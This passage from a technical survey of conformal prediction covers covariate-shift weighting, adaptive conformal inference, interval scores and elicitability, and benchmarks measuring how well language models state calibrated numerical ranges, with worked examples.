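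Weighting is useful when the new outcomes are unavailable. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026) use it in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* to predict LDL cholesterol in today's US population from earlier waves of a national health survey that measured it only in some years. The weights have to account for changes in the population and the survey's oversampling of minorities. In simulations, the method's coverage was close to the target, while the coverage of an existing method that weights only by group could be well above or below it.

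The ratio w(x) is defined only for inputs that could have occurred in the old data, so weighting does nothing for an input of 4 if calibration inputs never exceed 3. The ratio usually has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can reduce coverage. Weighting also makes coverage depend more on which calibration cases happen to be drawn, because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that coverage given the calibration data is generally worse than without a shift, and repairs this by setting a higher target coverage.

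Rafe and Das tried building their survey's weights into the group thresholds because their respondents did not perfectly represent the US population. Overall coverage fell from 90.8% to 89.8%, and the gap between groups grew from 14.7 to 17.7 points. The unweighted thresholds had already reached the overall target, so the weights had little to correct, and they probably made the small groups' thresholds even less stable.

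Weighting cannot help when the relationship itself changes, as when a machine wears out. If the true outputs arrive soon after each prediction, an analyst can use adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. It adjusts the working miscoverage level after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001. The level stays put on average only if one case in ten is a miss.

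If online adjustment starts from α = 0.1 with step size γ, the share of misses after N cases differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γN). For γ = 0.01, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the widths fluctuate more. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, but Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that it would hold even for completely random sets, provided the method returns every value when the level drops to 0 and none when it reaches 1. Online adjustment therefore restores the long-run average but guarantees nothing about any particular input.

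### Does width measure uncertainty?

People naturally read a wide interval as a sign of high uncertainty, and there is a good argument for doing so. If the output is f(x) plus normal noise with standard deviation σ(x), the shortest interval with 95% coverage at each input is f(x) ± 1.96σ(x), so its width is proportional to σ(x). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal intervals can approach the shortest possible length when the score captures the true distribution.

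Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, objects that the size of a conformal set is only ordinal, meaning that a larger set typically indicates more uncertainty, but a set twice as large does not indicate twice as much. Even the order can depend on the scale. For example, a price interval of $1,000,000 to $1,200,000 for a house is twice as wide in dollars as one of $100,000 to $200,000 for a flat, but on a logarithmic scale, which compares percentages, the flat's interval is almost four times as wide.

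To remedy this, Caprio derives a set of probability distributions from the same data and measures the size of that set instead of the width of the interval. Under certain conditions, including a bounded range of outcomes and a continuous score, these distributions yield exactly the same conformal set. Doubling the size of the set of distributions corresponds to squaring the largest number of distributions in it that completely contradict one another. This gives epistemic uncertainty a proper scale when measured by the size of that set, but the width of the interval still lacks one.

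A more practical objection is that coverage puts little constraint on width. The courier's intervals were equally wide in the city and the countryside, although rural deliveries were almost three times as variable. Width also depends on the score. Suppose a model trained on old data now predicts 5 units too low on average, and its errors vary normally around that average with standard deviation 1. Using absolute residuals as the score gives a 90% interval 12.6 units wide. Using each residual's distance from the average residual corrects the bias and narrows the interval to 3.3 units, with the same coverage. Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, propose a score that moves towards this correction when the average residual is far from zero. When the model is unbiased and there are few calibration cases, estimating the average would only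 add noise.

The argument from normal noise applies to the ideal interval, and a method can have marginal coverage without producing that interval. Whether width tracks the spread therefore has to be checked on held-out data. If it does, wide and narrow intervals should miss equally often. In the experiments by Rubi and Katz, wide intervals missed less often than narrow ones, so the widths exaggerated the differences in uncertainty between cases.

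### When the two kinds of range disagree

The range of predictions across plausible models can be narrow even when outcomes are noisy. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, measure epistemic uncertainty by how much plausible models disagree, so it is zero when they all agree, however noisy the outcome. With data from enough rural deliveries, every good model might predict an average time within a minute of 60 minutes, while a 90% interval for the next delivery still runs from about 12 to 108 minutes. The actual delivery time would almost always fall outside the range of the models' predictions.

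A coverage interval can be too narrow far from the data. In the running example, the split conformal interval calibrated on the third observation is 38.4 ± 0.42 at input 40, as wide as at input 4. The lines that stay within 0.5 of all three observations give predictions from 37.3 to 46.0 at input 40, a range about ten times as wide. Scaling the residuals by the input would widen the conformal interval to 38.4 ± 5.6, but the calibration procedure doesn't require this, and neither interval has a guarantee so far from the data. The range over lines is a better warning of the uncertainty here, although it still assumes that the relationship is a straight line.

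## How a predicted range is scored

When methods give different ranges for the same case, an analyst can compare them on held-out cases where the true output is known. Analysts usually report the measured coverage and the average width separately, but a method can easily score well on both without giving useful ranges. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström's coin-flip predictor, for example, chooses at random between the whole number line and an empty set, and it can have exactly 90% coverage. Its infinite average width should reveal the problem, but evaluators sometimes leave infinite intervals out of the average and report their share separately, as Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström do in their experiments. The average width is then zero, because only the empty sets are counted.

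*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that random sets can also make finite intervals look shorter. Suppose a model's predictions are 20 units too low on average, and its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the nonconformity score is the absolute residual, the model's 90% intervals are 42.6 units wide and its 97.5% intervals are 43.9 units wide. A method that returns the 97.5% interval for a random 12 in 13 cases and an empty set for the rest still has 90% coverage, but its average width is 40.5. The paper proposes checking whether a method returns the same set when rerun on the same input. This check would detect the random method, but not a fixed rule that returns an empty set for every order number divisible by 13.

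A method can also lower its average width, without any empty sets, by covering one group less often than another. The courier's separate margins for city and countryside gave both groups 90% coverage, with an average margin of 22.7 minutes. Margins of 18.6 minutes in the city and 33.5 in the countryside also give 90% coverage overall and reduce the average to 21.6, but rural coverage falls to 75%.

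### The interval score

The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and a true value y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. Lower is better. With α = 0.1, each unit of distance costs 20. If the true value is 6, the interval from 3 to 5 scores 2 + 20 = 22, while the interval from 2 to 7 scores only its width, 5. By convention the distance to an empty set is infinite, so the coin-flip predictor gets an infinite score on every case.

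The table scores four of the ranges from the running example at input 4, for two possible values of the new measurement.

| Range | Ends | Score if the output is 4.3 | Score if the output is 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest band | 3.84–4.32 | 0.48 | 18.08 |
| Quantile regression | 3.60–4.80 | 1.20 | 9.20 |
| Noise limit of 0.5 | 3.23–5.10 | 1.87 | 3.87 |
| Textbook 90% interval | 3.09–5.31 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

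The ranges rank in opposite orders by score under the two outcomes, so a single case gives almost no evidence about which method is better. Analysts therefore average the score over many cases.

The interval score also equals 2/α times the sum of two quantile-regression losses, called pinball losses, one for each end of the interval. For the interval from 3 to 5 and a true value of 6, the lower end has a loss of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the upper end has a loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Their sum is 1.10, and multiplying by 20 gives 22 again. Each pinball loss is lowest on average at its own quantile, so the interval with the best expected score runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

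### Proper scores and elicitable answers

A scoring rule for forecasts of a whole probability distribution is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) uses a matching definition for a single feature of the distribution, such as its mean or an interval. A feature is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, its correct value and no other gets the best expected score.

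The mean is elicitable because reporting it minimizes expected squared error, but the variance is not elicitable. An output that is always 0 or always 1 has variance 0. If a scoring rule made 0 the best answer in both cases, it would also make 0 the best answer when a fair coin toss decides between them, because the expected score is then the average of the other two, even though the variance is now 0.25.

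The interval score makes the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles elicitable. Simpler rules can fail to keep coverage at 90%. Suppose the courier scores each interval by its width plus a fixed penalty for a miss, and sets the penalty at 97 minutes so that the best interval for city deliveries covers 90% of them. The best interval for countryside deliveries then covers only 55%, because extra coverage there takes more minutes of width. The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with the size of the miss.

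### Why no score picks out the shortest interval

Many people who want a 90% interval want the shortest one. When outcomes are skewed, this differs from the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose waiting times for a bus follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so short waits are the most common. The quantile interval runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes, while the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23.0. The shortest interval is 22% narrower with the same coverage. Its expected interval score is still worse, at 43.0 compared with 39.7, because long waits exceed its upper end by more.

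A different scoring rule can't fix this in general. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the shortest interval is not elicitable for broad classes of distributions. One of their examples shows why. In it, 90% of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 2 and 5, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. If a tiny share of the outcomes, say one in a million, moves from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 90% of outcomes, and the shortest 90% interval becomes 0 to 2.

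Expected scores can't jump like that. If a rule gave 0 to 1 a strictly better expected score than 0 to 2 before the change, 0 to 1 would still score better after a small enough change, although it would no longer be the right answer. The proofs rely on distributions with gaps, like this one, or on distributions of counts. Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open for distributions without gaps, such as mixtures of normal distributions. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the two intervals coincide, so the problem doesn't arise.

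A competition organizer has no obvious way to make forecasters report their true shortest intervals, and Brehmer and Gneiting recommend asking for the two quantiles instead. The result also affects how to read comparisons of training methods. Su and colleagues trained their network to produce narrow intervals for skewed domain prices, so ranking methods by interval score would measure something the network was not trained for.

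### Questions with several right answers

A request for a 90% interval has many correct answers. If an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the intervals from 0 to 0.9 and from 0.05 to 0.95 are both correct. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to score such questions. With a selective score, the forecaster reports one answer, and any correct one is best. With an exhaustive score, the forecaster must report the complete set of correct answers. The paper's main theorem states that, under mild conditions, a question can have a strict score of one kind or the other but not both; some questions have neither.

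Quantiles have a selective score, meaning that when several values qualify as the 5% quantile, they all have the same expected pinball loss. No score can make the full list of these values the only best answer. This can matter for counts. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. For an 80% interval, the ranges 1–2 and 0–3 have the same expected interval score of 3, although the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers all of them.

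The reverse is true of intervals with at least 90% coverage, which have an exhaustive score but no selective one. In the exhaustive score that Fissler and colleagues construct, the forecaster lists every interval they believe qualifies. In effect, listing an interval subtracts 0.9 points and adds 1 point if the interval contains the outcome, so it raises the score on average exactly when the interval's coverage is above 90%. The theorem then rules out a selective score, so an evaluator who receives one interval per case can't use a score under which all intervals with at least 90% coverage, and no others, are best. This is awkward for conformal prediction, which guarantees only that level of coverage. The evaluator has to ask for something more specific, such as the two quantiles.

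Specifying which interval to predict does not guarantee that a score exists. For some classes of distributions, the shortest interval has neither kind of score. Fissler and colleagues also show that, under technical conditions, no smooth score exists for the 90% interval centred on the mean. Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals produces intervals centred on an estimate of the mean. If the noise is symmetric, though, the ideal interval centred on the mean is also the interval between the quantiles.

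### Scores on a log scale

An average of interval scores in dollars depends mostly on expensive items. Suppose a house with a predicted range of $1,000,000 to $1,200,000 sells for $1,300,000, and a flat with a range of $100,000 to $200,000 sells for $250,000. At α = 0.1, the house scores 2.2 million and the flat 1.1 million. If we first take the natural logarithm of the price and both ends of the range, the house scores 1.8 and the flat 5.2. The flat does worse on this scale because its price was 25% above its range, while the house's was 8% above.

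Taking the logarithm does not change which interval is best. The 95% quantile of the log price is the log of the 95% quantile of the price, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that any strictly increasing transformation gives a score with the same best answer, provided the expected scores are finite. The logarithm does change how much each case counts, so it can change which of two imperfect methods scores better. The shortest interval, though, can change with the scale.

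The ordinary interval score has the advantage of staying the same when a constant is added to every value. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only score with this property among those that treat misses above and below alike. A log score depends on where zero is, and it is undefined if the lower end of a range is zero or negative.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

Measured coverage is a proportion, so with n independent test cases its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage. At 90% coverage and 1,000 cases, this is 0.95 percentage points. A measured coverage of 88% is then about two standard errors below the target, which suggests that the true coverage is below 90% but doesn't prove it. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) includes a simulation in which one forecaster knew the true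 distribution of every outcome, and that forecaster's 90% intervals contained 88% of 1,000 outcomes.

Suppose a method's ranges are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time but do so only 88% of the time. An analyst needs roughly 1,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true coverage is 89%, the analyst needs about 7,200 cases.

The interval score is even less sensitive to such small errors. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal 90% interval has an expected score of 4.13, and one that covers 88% scores 4.14. The standard error of the average score over 1,000 cases is about 0.11, several times the difference. The score hardly changes because the narrower interval's reduction in width nearly offsets its added penalties. Someone who has promised 90% coverage in a contract should therefore also check coverage.

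A method's score depends on which training cases were sampled, and adding test cases doesn't remove that variation. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random training sets of each size and tested them all on the same held-out cases. With 50 training cases, the measured coverage of a dropout ensemble had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across training sets. For SWAG, which draws networks from a distribution fitted to weights saved during training, it was 16.9 points. Rankings also changed with the amount of data. With 50 training cases from a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the dropout ensemble ranked above a deep ensemble, but with 200 it ranked below.

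Zhan and colleagues ranked the methods by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome. CRPS amounts to averaging the pinball loss over all quantile levels, so a method can do well even if its 5% and 95% quantiles are poor. Even with 500 training cases, CRPS and the interval score sometimes ranked the methods differently.

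### When the metric decides the winner

Allen and colleagues compared eight methods on predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive. All had coverage of 89% to 91%. A neural network with conformalized quantile regression (CQR) had the smallest average width, 1.11, compared with 1.57 for a quantile network without the conformal correction. But the uncorrected network had the better interval score, 4.34 compared with 6.17 for CQR. Both missed about one case in ten, but these figures imply that the CQR misses were about twice as far outside the interval, a distance that neither coverage nor width measures.

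To find out why a score is poor, Allen and colleagues split its average into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of one fixed interval, taken from the quantiles of all outcomes. Discrimination is how much the method's intervals would improve on that score if their ends were corrected, keeping only the intervals' order from lowest to highest. Miscalibration is how much worse the intervals score without that correction. Estimating these terms takes about 500 test cases or more and assumes that higher intervals generally go with higher outcomes. On data about Tennessee pupils, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most of the eight methods. The fixed interval, which ignores the inputs, would have scored better than those methods, even though all eight had coverage between 87% and 91%.

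In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) applied four recalibration methods, which adjust a model's stated uncertainty after training, to models for 16 real datasets. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these methods look successful by choosing the metric.

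To see which metrics to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with known errors and then made the predictions worse. When they multiplied every predicted standard deviation by 0.9, most proper scores, including the interval score, generally did not change by more than 3%, the threshold they used for counting a change. With normal noise, a 90% interval that is 10% too narrow covers 86% of cases, but its expected interval score is only 1.5% worse, which is below that threshold.

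In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the predictions themselves by 0.9, and most proper scores improved. They treat this as an error, but the scores may have been right. The simulation made each prediction by adding noise to the true value, which tends to make predictions too extreme, so shrinking them can make them more accurate. If the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, shrinking the predictions by a tenth lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

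Wibbeke and colleagues recommend two other metrics, but a model can score perfectly or almost perfectly on either without predicting useful ranges. The coverage width-based criterion, like the LUBE loss, is zero, its best value, for intervals of zero width. The expected normalized calibration error groups cases by their predicted standard deviation and compares it with the actual error in each group. A model that predicts the overall mean and standard deviation for every case would score close to zero on a large dataset, even though its predictions don't depend on the inputs.

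Proper scores can't be gamed in this way, but they can rank imperfect models differently because each weights errors differently. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for tabular foundation models, therefore reports seven kinds of proper score, including CRPS and the interval score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to study how further training on different proper scores affects TabPFN, and notes that it is still hard to determine from experiments which score suits a given task. If users will act on 90% intervals, the interval score at α = 0.1 evaluates those intervals directly, while CRPS also counts errors in parts of the distribution that users never see.

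## How well language models state their own ranges

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can also answer a numerical question with a range. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027 in *QuantSightBench* (2026), it answered about 4.76 million and added an unrequested range of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody fitted this range to cases with known outputs, and no theorem guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value. The only way to find out is to collect many of them and measure their coverage.

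### Four ways to get a range

The simplest way to get a range from a language model is to ask for its two ends. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, ask for a 99% interval from 10^L to 10^U, where L and U are whole numbers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asks for a point estimate and a 95% interval. It discards replies that don't contain three usable numbers, and most of these replies are requests for clarification. Discarding them seems reasonable, but it means the measured coverage applies only to the questions the model answered.

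A second way to get a range is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling turned on, and take quantiles of the answers. From 100 answers, a 90% interval runs from about the fifth lowest to the fifth highest. The width of this interval depends only on how much the answers vary, so a model that gives the same wrong number 100 times gets an interval of zero width.

The third way uses token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model must answer with an exponent of ten and assigns 45% to 3, 30% to 4, 17% to 2 and 5% to 5. Adding the most likely values until their total exceeds 90% gives 3, 4 and 2, so the range is 100 to 10,000. This takes a single query, but the model's provider has to reveal the probabilities. Epstein and colleagues could use this method on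 only one of the three commercial models they tested.

The fourth way is to train a small network, called a probe, to predict the quantiles of the model's answers from its activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question. This requires access to the activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

### Forecasts of news events

QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, tests the first method on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all 11 tested models ended. The models had to give 90% intervals in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

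With the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. The models' intervals therefore missed two to four times as often as 90% intervals should. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 is uncertain, but every model clearly fell short of 90%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

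Coverage was worse for large quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges covered more than 80% of outcomes. When it was above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. Sorting the questions by outcome may cause some of this decline, because a quantity that turns out unexpectedly large moves into a higher group and is also more likely to fall outside the range. This would happen even to a perfect forecaster. It probably explains only a small part of the decline, because the question usually makes the rough size of the answer clear.

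The models' intervals covered more outcomes when the prompt asked for 90% coverage. Coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval score also improved, from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4. Qin and Andriushchenko calculate this score on a log scale. If the logarithms are natural, a true value twice the upper end of the interval adds 13.9 points, so a few very large misses can dominate the average.

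In the setting with background information, they also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows the coverage of the 90% intervals.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

Only Opus 4.5 improved much. GPT-5.1 started with the highest coverage and gained nothing from high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* similarly found that larger models do better but extra reasoning doesn't always help. Searching for more information didn't reliably help either. It helped weaker models such as DeepSeek v3.2 most, while GPT-5.1's coverage with the search tool was 74.6%, slightly lower than any of its figures in the table.

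Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model gave wider intervals when its estimates were less accurate, and conclude that the widths partly reflect the models' uncertainty. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they divide both the width and the error by the true value, which can create this pattern by itself. For example, if a model answers "80 to 120" and the true value is 100, the relative width is 0.4 and the relative error of the midpoint is 0. If the true value is 10, the same answer has a relative width of 4 and a relative error of 9.

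### Rough estimates and the missing tails

FermiEval, which Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025, uses questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each correct answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. The team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, all small, inexpensive models of the time. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time.

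Coverage also hardly changed with the level requested. GPT-4o mini covered 63% of answers when asked for 90% intervals, 59% when asked for 95%, and 64% when asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues measured the interval score in powers of ten. At the 99% level, each power of ten by which an interval misses the correct answer adds a 200-point penalty, and the three models scored between 238 and 322. Every answer in the dataset lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so giving that whole range for every question would have scored 200, better than all three models.

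Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage with split conformal prediction. They calibrated the stated intervals on 500 questions, using the score from conformalized quantile regression (CQR), measured in powers of ten. On the other 500 questions, coverage was close to the requested level for all three models. They report that the interval score fell by 54% overall, but most of the benefit was for 99% intervals, where it fell by 59%, compared with 28% for 95% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals. The correction is specific to this kind of question, so a user who asks about next year's silver deficit would need a new calibration set.

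Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage is flat because models leave out the tails of their own distributions. Their "perception tunnel" hypothesis assumes that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer, but uses only a continuous slice of it each time it answers. The slice has a random position and contains a share β of the distribution, and the model reports the slice's quantiles. Its interval then covers a share (1 − α)β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, the expected coverage is 58.5% for 90% intervals, 61.8% for 95% and 64.4% for 99%. GPT-4o mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% are compatible with this, since each has a standard error of about two points.

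However, they fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the model gives intervals of about the same width whatever level the user requests. The distribution itself may also be wrong, in which case restoring its tails wouldn't be enough.

Asking the same question many times could distinguish between these explanations. If the slice moves at random, the intervals should move too. With β = 0.65, the lower end of a 99% interval would fall anywhere from the 0.3% to the 35% quantile of the model's full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 0.5% quantile of many lower ends and the 99.5% quantile of many upper ends together give the correct 99% interval if their hypothesis is right. If the model just tends to give narrow intervals, it would return nearly the same one each time, and combining them would change little. Epstein and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their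 hypothesis remains mostly untested, although it fits the flat coverage.

Two other results bear indirectly on the hypothesis. In the first, intervals built from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities had 85%, 89% and 90% coverage at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The model's probabilities are therefore more spread out than the ranges it writes down, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Coverage may have stopped at 90% because the provider reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which again cuts off the tails. These intervals scored better than the stated ones at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at the 90% level.

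The second is from QuantSightBench, where GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when asked for 95% coverage instead of 80%, but not by enough. A fixed width therefore can't fully explain the results for these newer models. The gap between requested and actual coverage grew with the requested level. The hypothesis also predicts this, because under it the gap is (1 − α)(1 − β).

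### Predicting how an algorithm will perform

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, report much lower coverage. In February 2026 they asked eight models to predict a range for how well each of four causal discovery algorithms, which infer from data which variables influence which, would perform on each of 13 datasets. The predicted range contained the algorithm's average result over 100 runs on that dataset in 15.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 39.4%, GPT-5.2 reached 15.4%, and ranges drawn at random reached 36.5%.

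These figures are hard to compare with those from QuantSightBench or FermiEval because the ranges had no clear target coverage. Venkatesh and colleagues averaged the answers to three prompts. In one they asked for a range containing 95% of typical results, and in the other two they asked for performance ranges without giving a level. Even so, 15.9% coverage is too low for almost any reasonable reading of the prompts.

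The comparison with random guessing also leaves out the width of the ranges. A range between two random points on a scale from 0 to 1 covers a third of the scale on average, so such ranges contain many of the true values by luck. The models' ranges may have missed more often partly because they were narrower.

Venkatesh and colleagues add that the predicted ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals for the true averages. Some of the extra width is appropriate, since a range that covers 95% of individual runs should be about ten times as wide as a confidence interval for the average of 100 runs. The more serious problem is that ranges this wide still missed the average, so their centres were far off.

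Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the models were recalling published results. Average coverage was 17.7% on nine well-known datasets and 11.7% on four that the researchers had created, and most models did better on the well-known ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with 36% on the well-known datasets and 47% on the new ones. Its result is the opposite of what recall would produce, but the researchers argue that the pattern across the four algorithms still suggests it.

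### Newer models that can run code

The models in these three tests date from 2024 to early 2026. The benchmark *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes more recent ones, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model receives a story, a table of data and a question, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. It can write and run code to answer the question. Some questions ask for a 95% interval.

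Every model's intervals covered too few of the true values. GPT-6 Astra's covered 46%, even though it had the best overall score on the benchmark's main exam and correctly answered 96% of the questions graded simply as right or wrong. A single run includes at most 34 questions about intervals, which is too few to rank the models but enough to rule out 95% coverage, since a model with that coverage would almost never score as low as 46%.

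An interval from CausalDS also differs from a forecast because the language model typically calculates it from data, with a formula that assumes the statistical model is correct. That assumption is risky because the benchmark replaces some variables with several noisy measurements of them. A standard formula accounts for the limited number of rows in the table, but not for the bias from treating a noisy measurement as the real variable. In that case, better coverage would require better statistical analysis, and stating ranges more cautiously might not be enough.

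### Reading the range from inside the model

Sampling is slow because a model writes each number one token at a time and must write many numbers to show their spread. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether that spread can be read from the model before it writes anything. The experiments gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, series of numbers to continue. This model writes each digit as a separate token, so the size of a number is not clear until the model writes a decimal point or stops adding digits.

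For each series, they collected 100 of the model's answers and its activations from the last eight layers. They trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of those answers from the activations, using the pinball loss from quantile regression. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts the value on that scale, because otherwise the largest numbers would dominate training.

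On artificial series like those used for training, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's answers. The size and spread of the model's answers were therefore largely determined before it wrote the first digit. A similar probe predicted the actual next number about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained it on real series and tested it on series from other real datasets, its 90% intervals contained 82.1% of the model's answers. When they trained it only on artificial series and tested it on real ones, the intervals contained 67.7%. They suspect the main difficulty is the range of magnitudes, because the answers varied from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³.

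All these figures measure coverage of the model's own answers. If those answers vary too little, as the results for GPT-4o mini and others might suggest, an accurate probe will produce intervals that are too narrow for the true outcomes. A user who wants valid intervals would still have to calibrate them on cases with known outcomes. The probe needs only one pass through the model instead of many, but training it requires sampled answers, and each new model needs its own probe.

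### Ranges for a judge's ratings

Developers often use one language model to rate the output of another, for example by scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns such a rating into a range for the score that human raters would give. The models that gave the ratings were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

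The judge reasons about the text, then writes its rating. Sheng and colleagues record the log probabilities of all five possible ratings at the position where the rating appears, counting "two" and "2" as the same. They feed these five numbers into a regression model that predicts the human score, and use a conformal method to set the width of the interval. If the judge puts nearly all its probability on 4, but human raters gave similar texts anything from 2 to 5, the interval will be wide.

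Many values inside such an interval are impossible. The average of three whole-number ratings is always a multiple of one third, so an interval from 3.4 to 4.9 contains only the scores 3.67, 4, 4.33 and 4.67. Shrinking it to 3.67–4.67 keeps all four, and expanding it to 3.33–5 adds two more. Sheng and colleagues found that moving the ends of intervals to possible scores raised coverage with almost no change in average width. In one case, coverage rose from 86.0% to 95.5% while the width stayed at 1.91.

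Before this adjustment, the 90% intervals averaged between about 0.6 and 3.9 points wide, depending on the task and method, on a scale where the widest possible interval is 4 points. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on news summaries, using the method that Sheng and colleagues thought best balanced width and coverage. The last column shows how closely the ranking of summaries by interval midpoint matched the human raters' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

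| Quality rated | Average width | Coverage | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 0.33 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 0.51 |

Sheng and colleagues suggest treating a wide interval as a warning that the judge's score is unreliable, and using narrow intervals to reduce manual review. The table gives a reason for caution, because the intervals for fluency are narrow even though the judge is worst at telling which summaries are more fluent. This can happen if human raters gave most summaries similar scores, since a narrow interval around the usual score will then usually contain the human score, whatever the judge does. For coherence, a width of 2.62 rules out only about a third of the scale, but the judge's ratings are more informative than for fluency.

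Interval width is more useful for comparing two texts rated on the same quality by the same method. Even then, a wide interval may mean either that the judge was undecided or that humans disagree about such texts. A developer who wants to send the least accurate ratings to a human should first check on held-out cases that those ratings get the widest intervals.

The midpoint of the interval was often a much better estimate than the judge's own rating. For fluency, it reduced GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.9 to 0.44. Most of this improvement probably comes from correcting a systematic bias, since the ranking improved only modestly. Sheng and colleagues also showed the judge the interval and asked it to rate the text again. When its first rating was outside the interval, the judge often kept that rating. If it could use fractions, it usually moved the rating to the nearest end of the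 interval, for example from 4 to 4.33.

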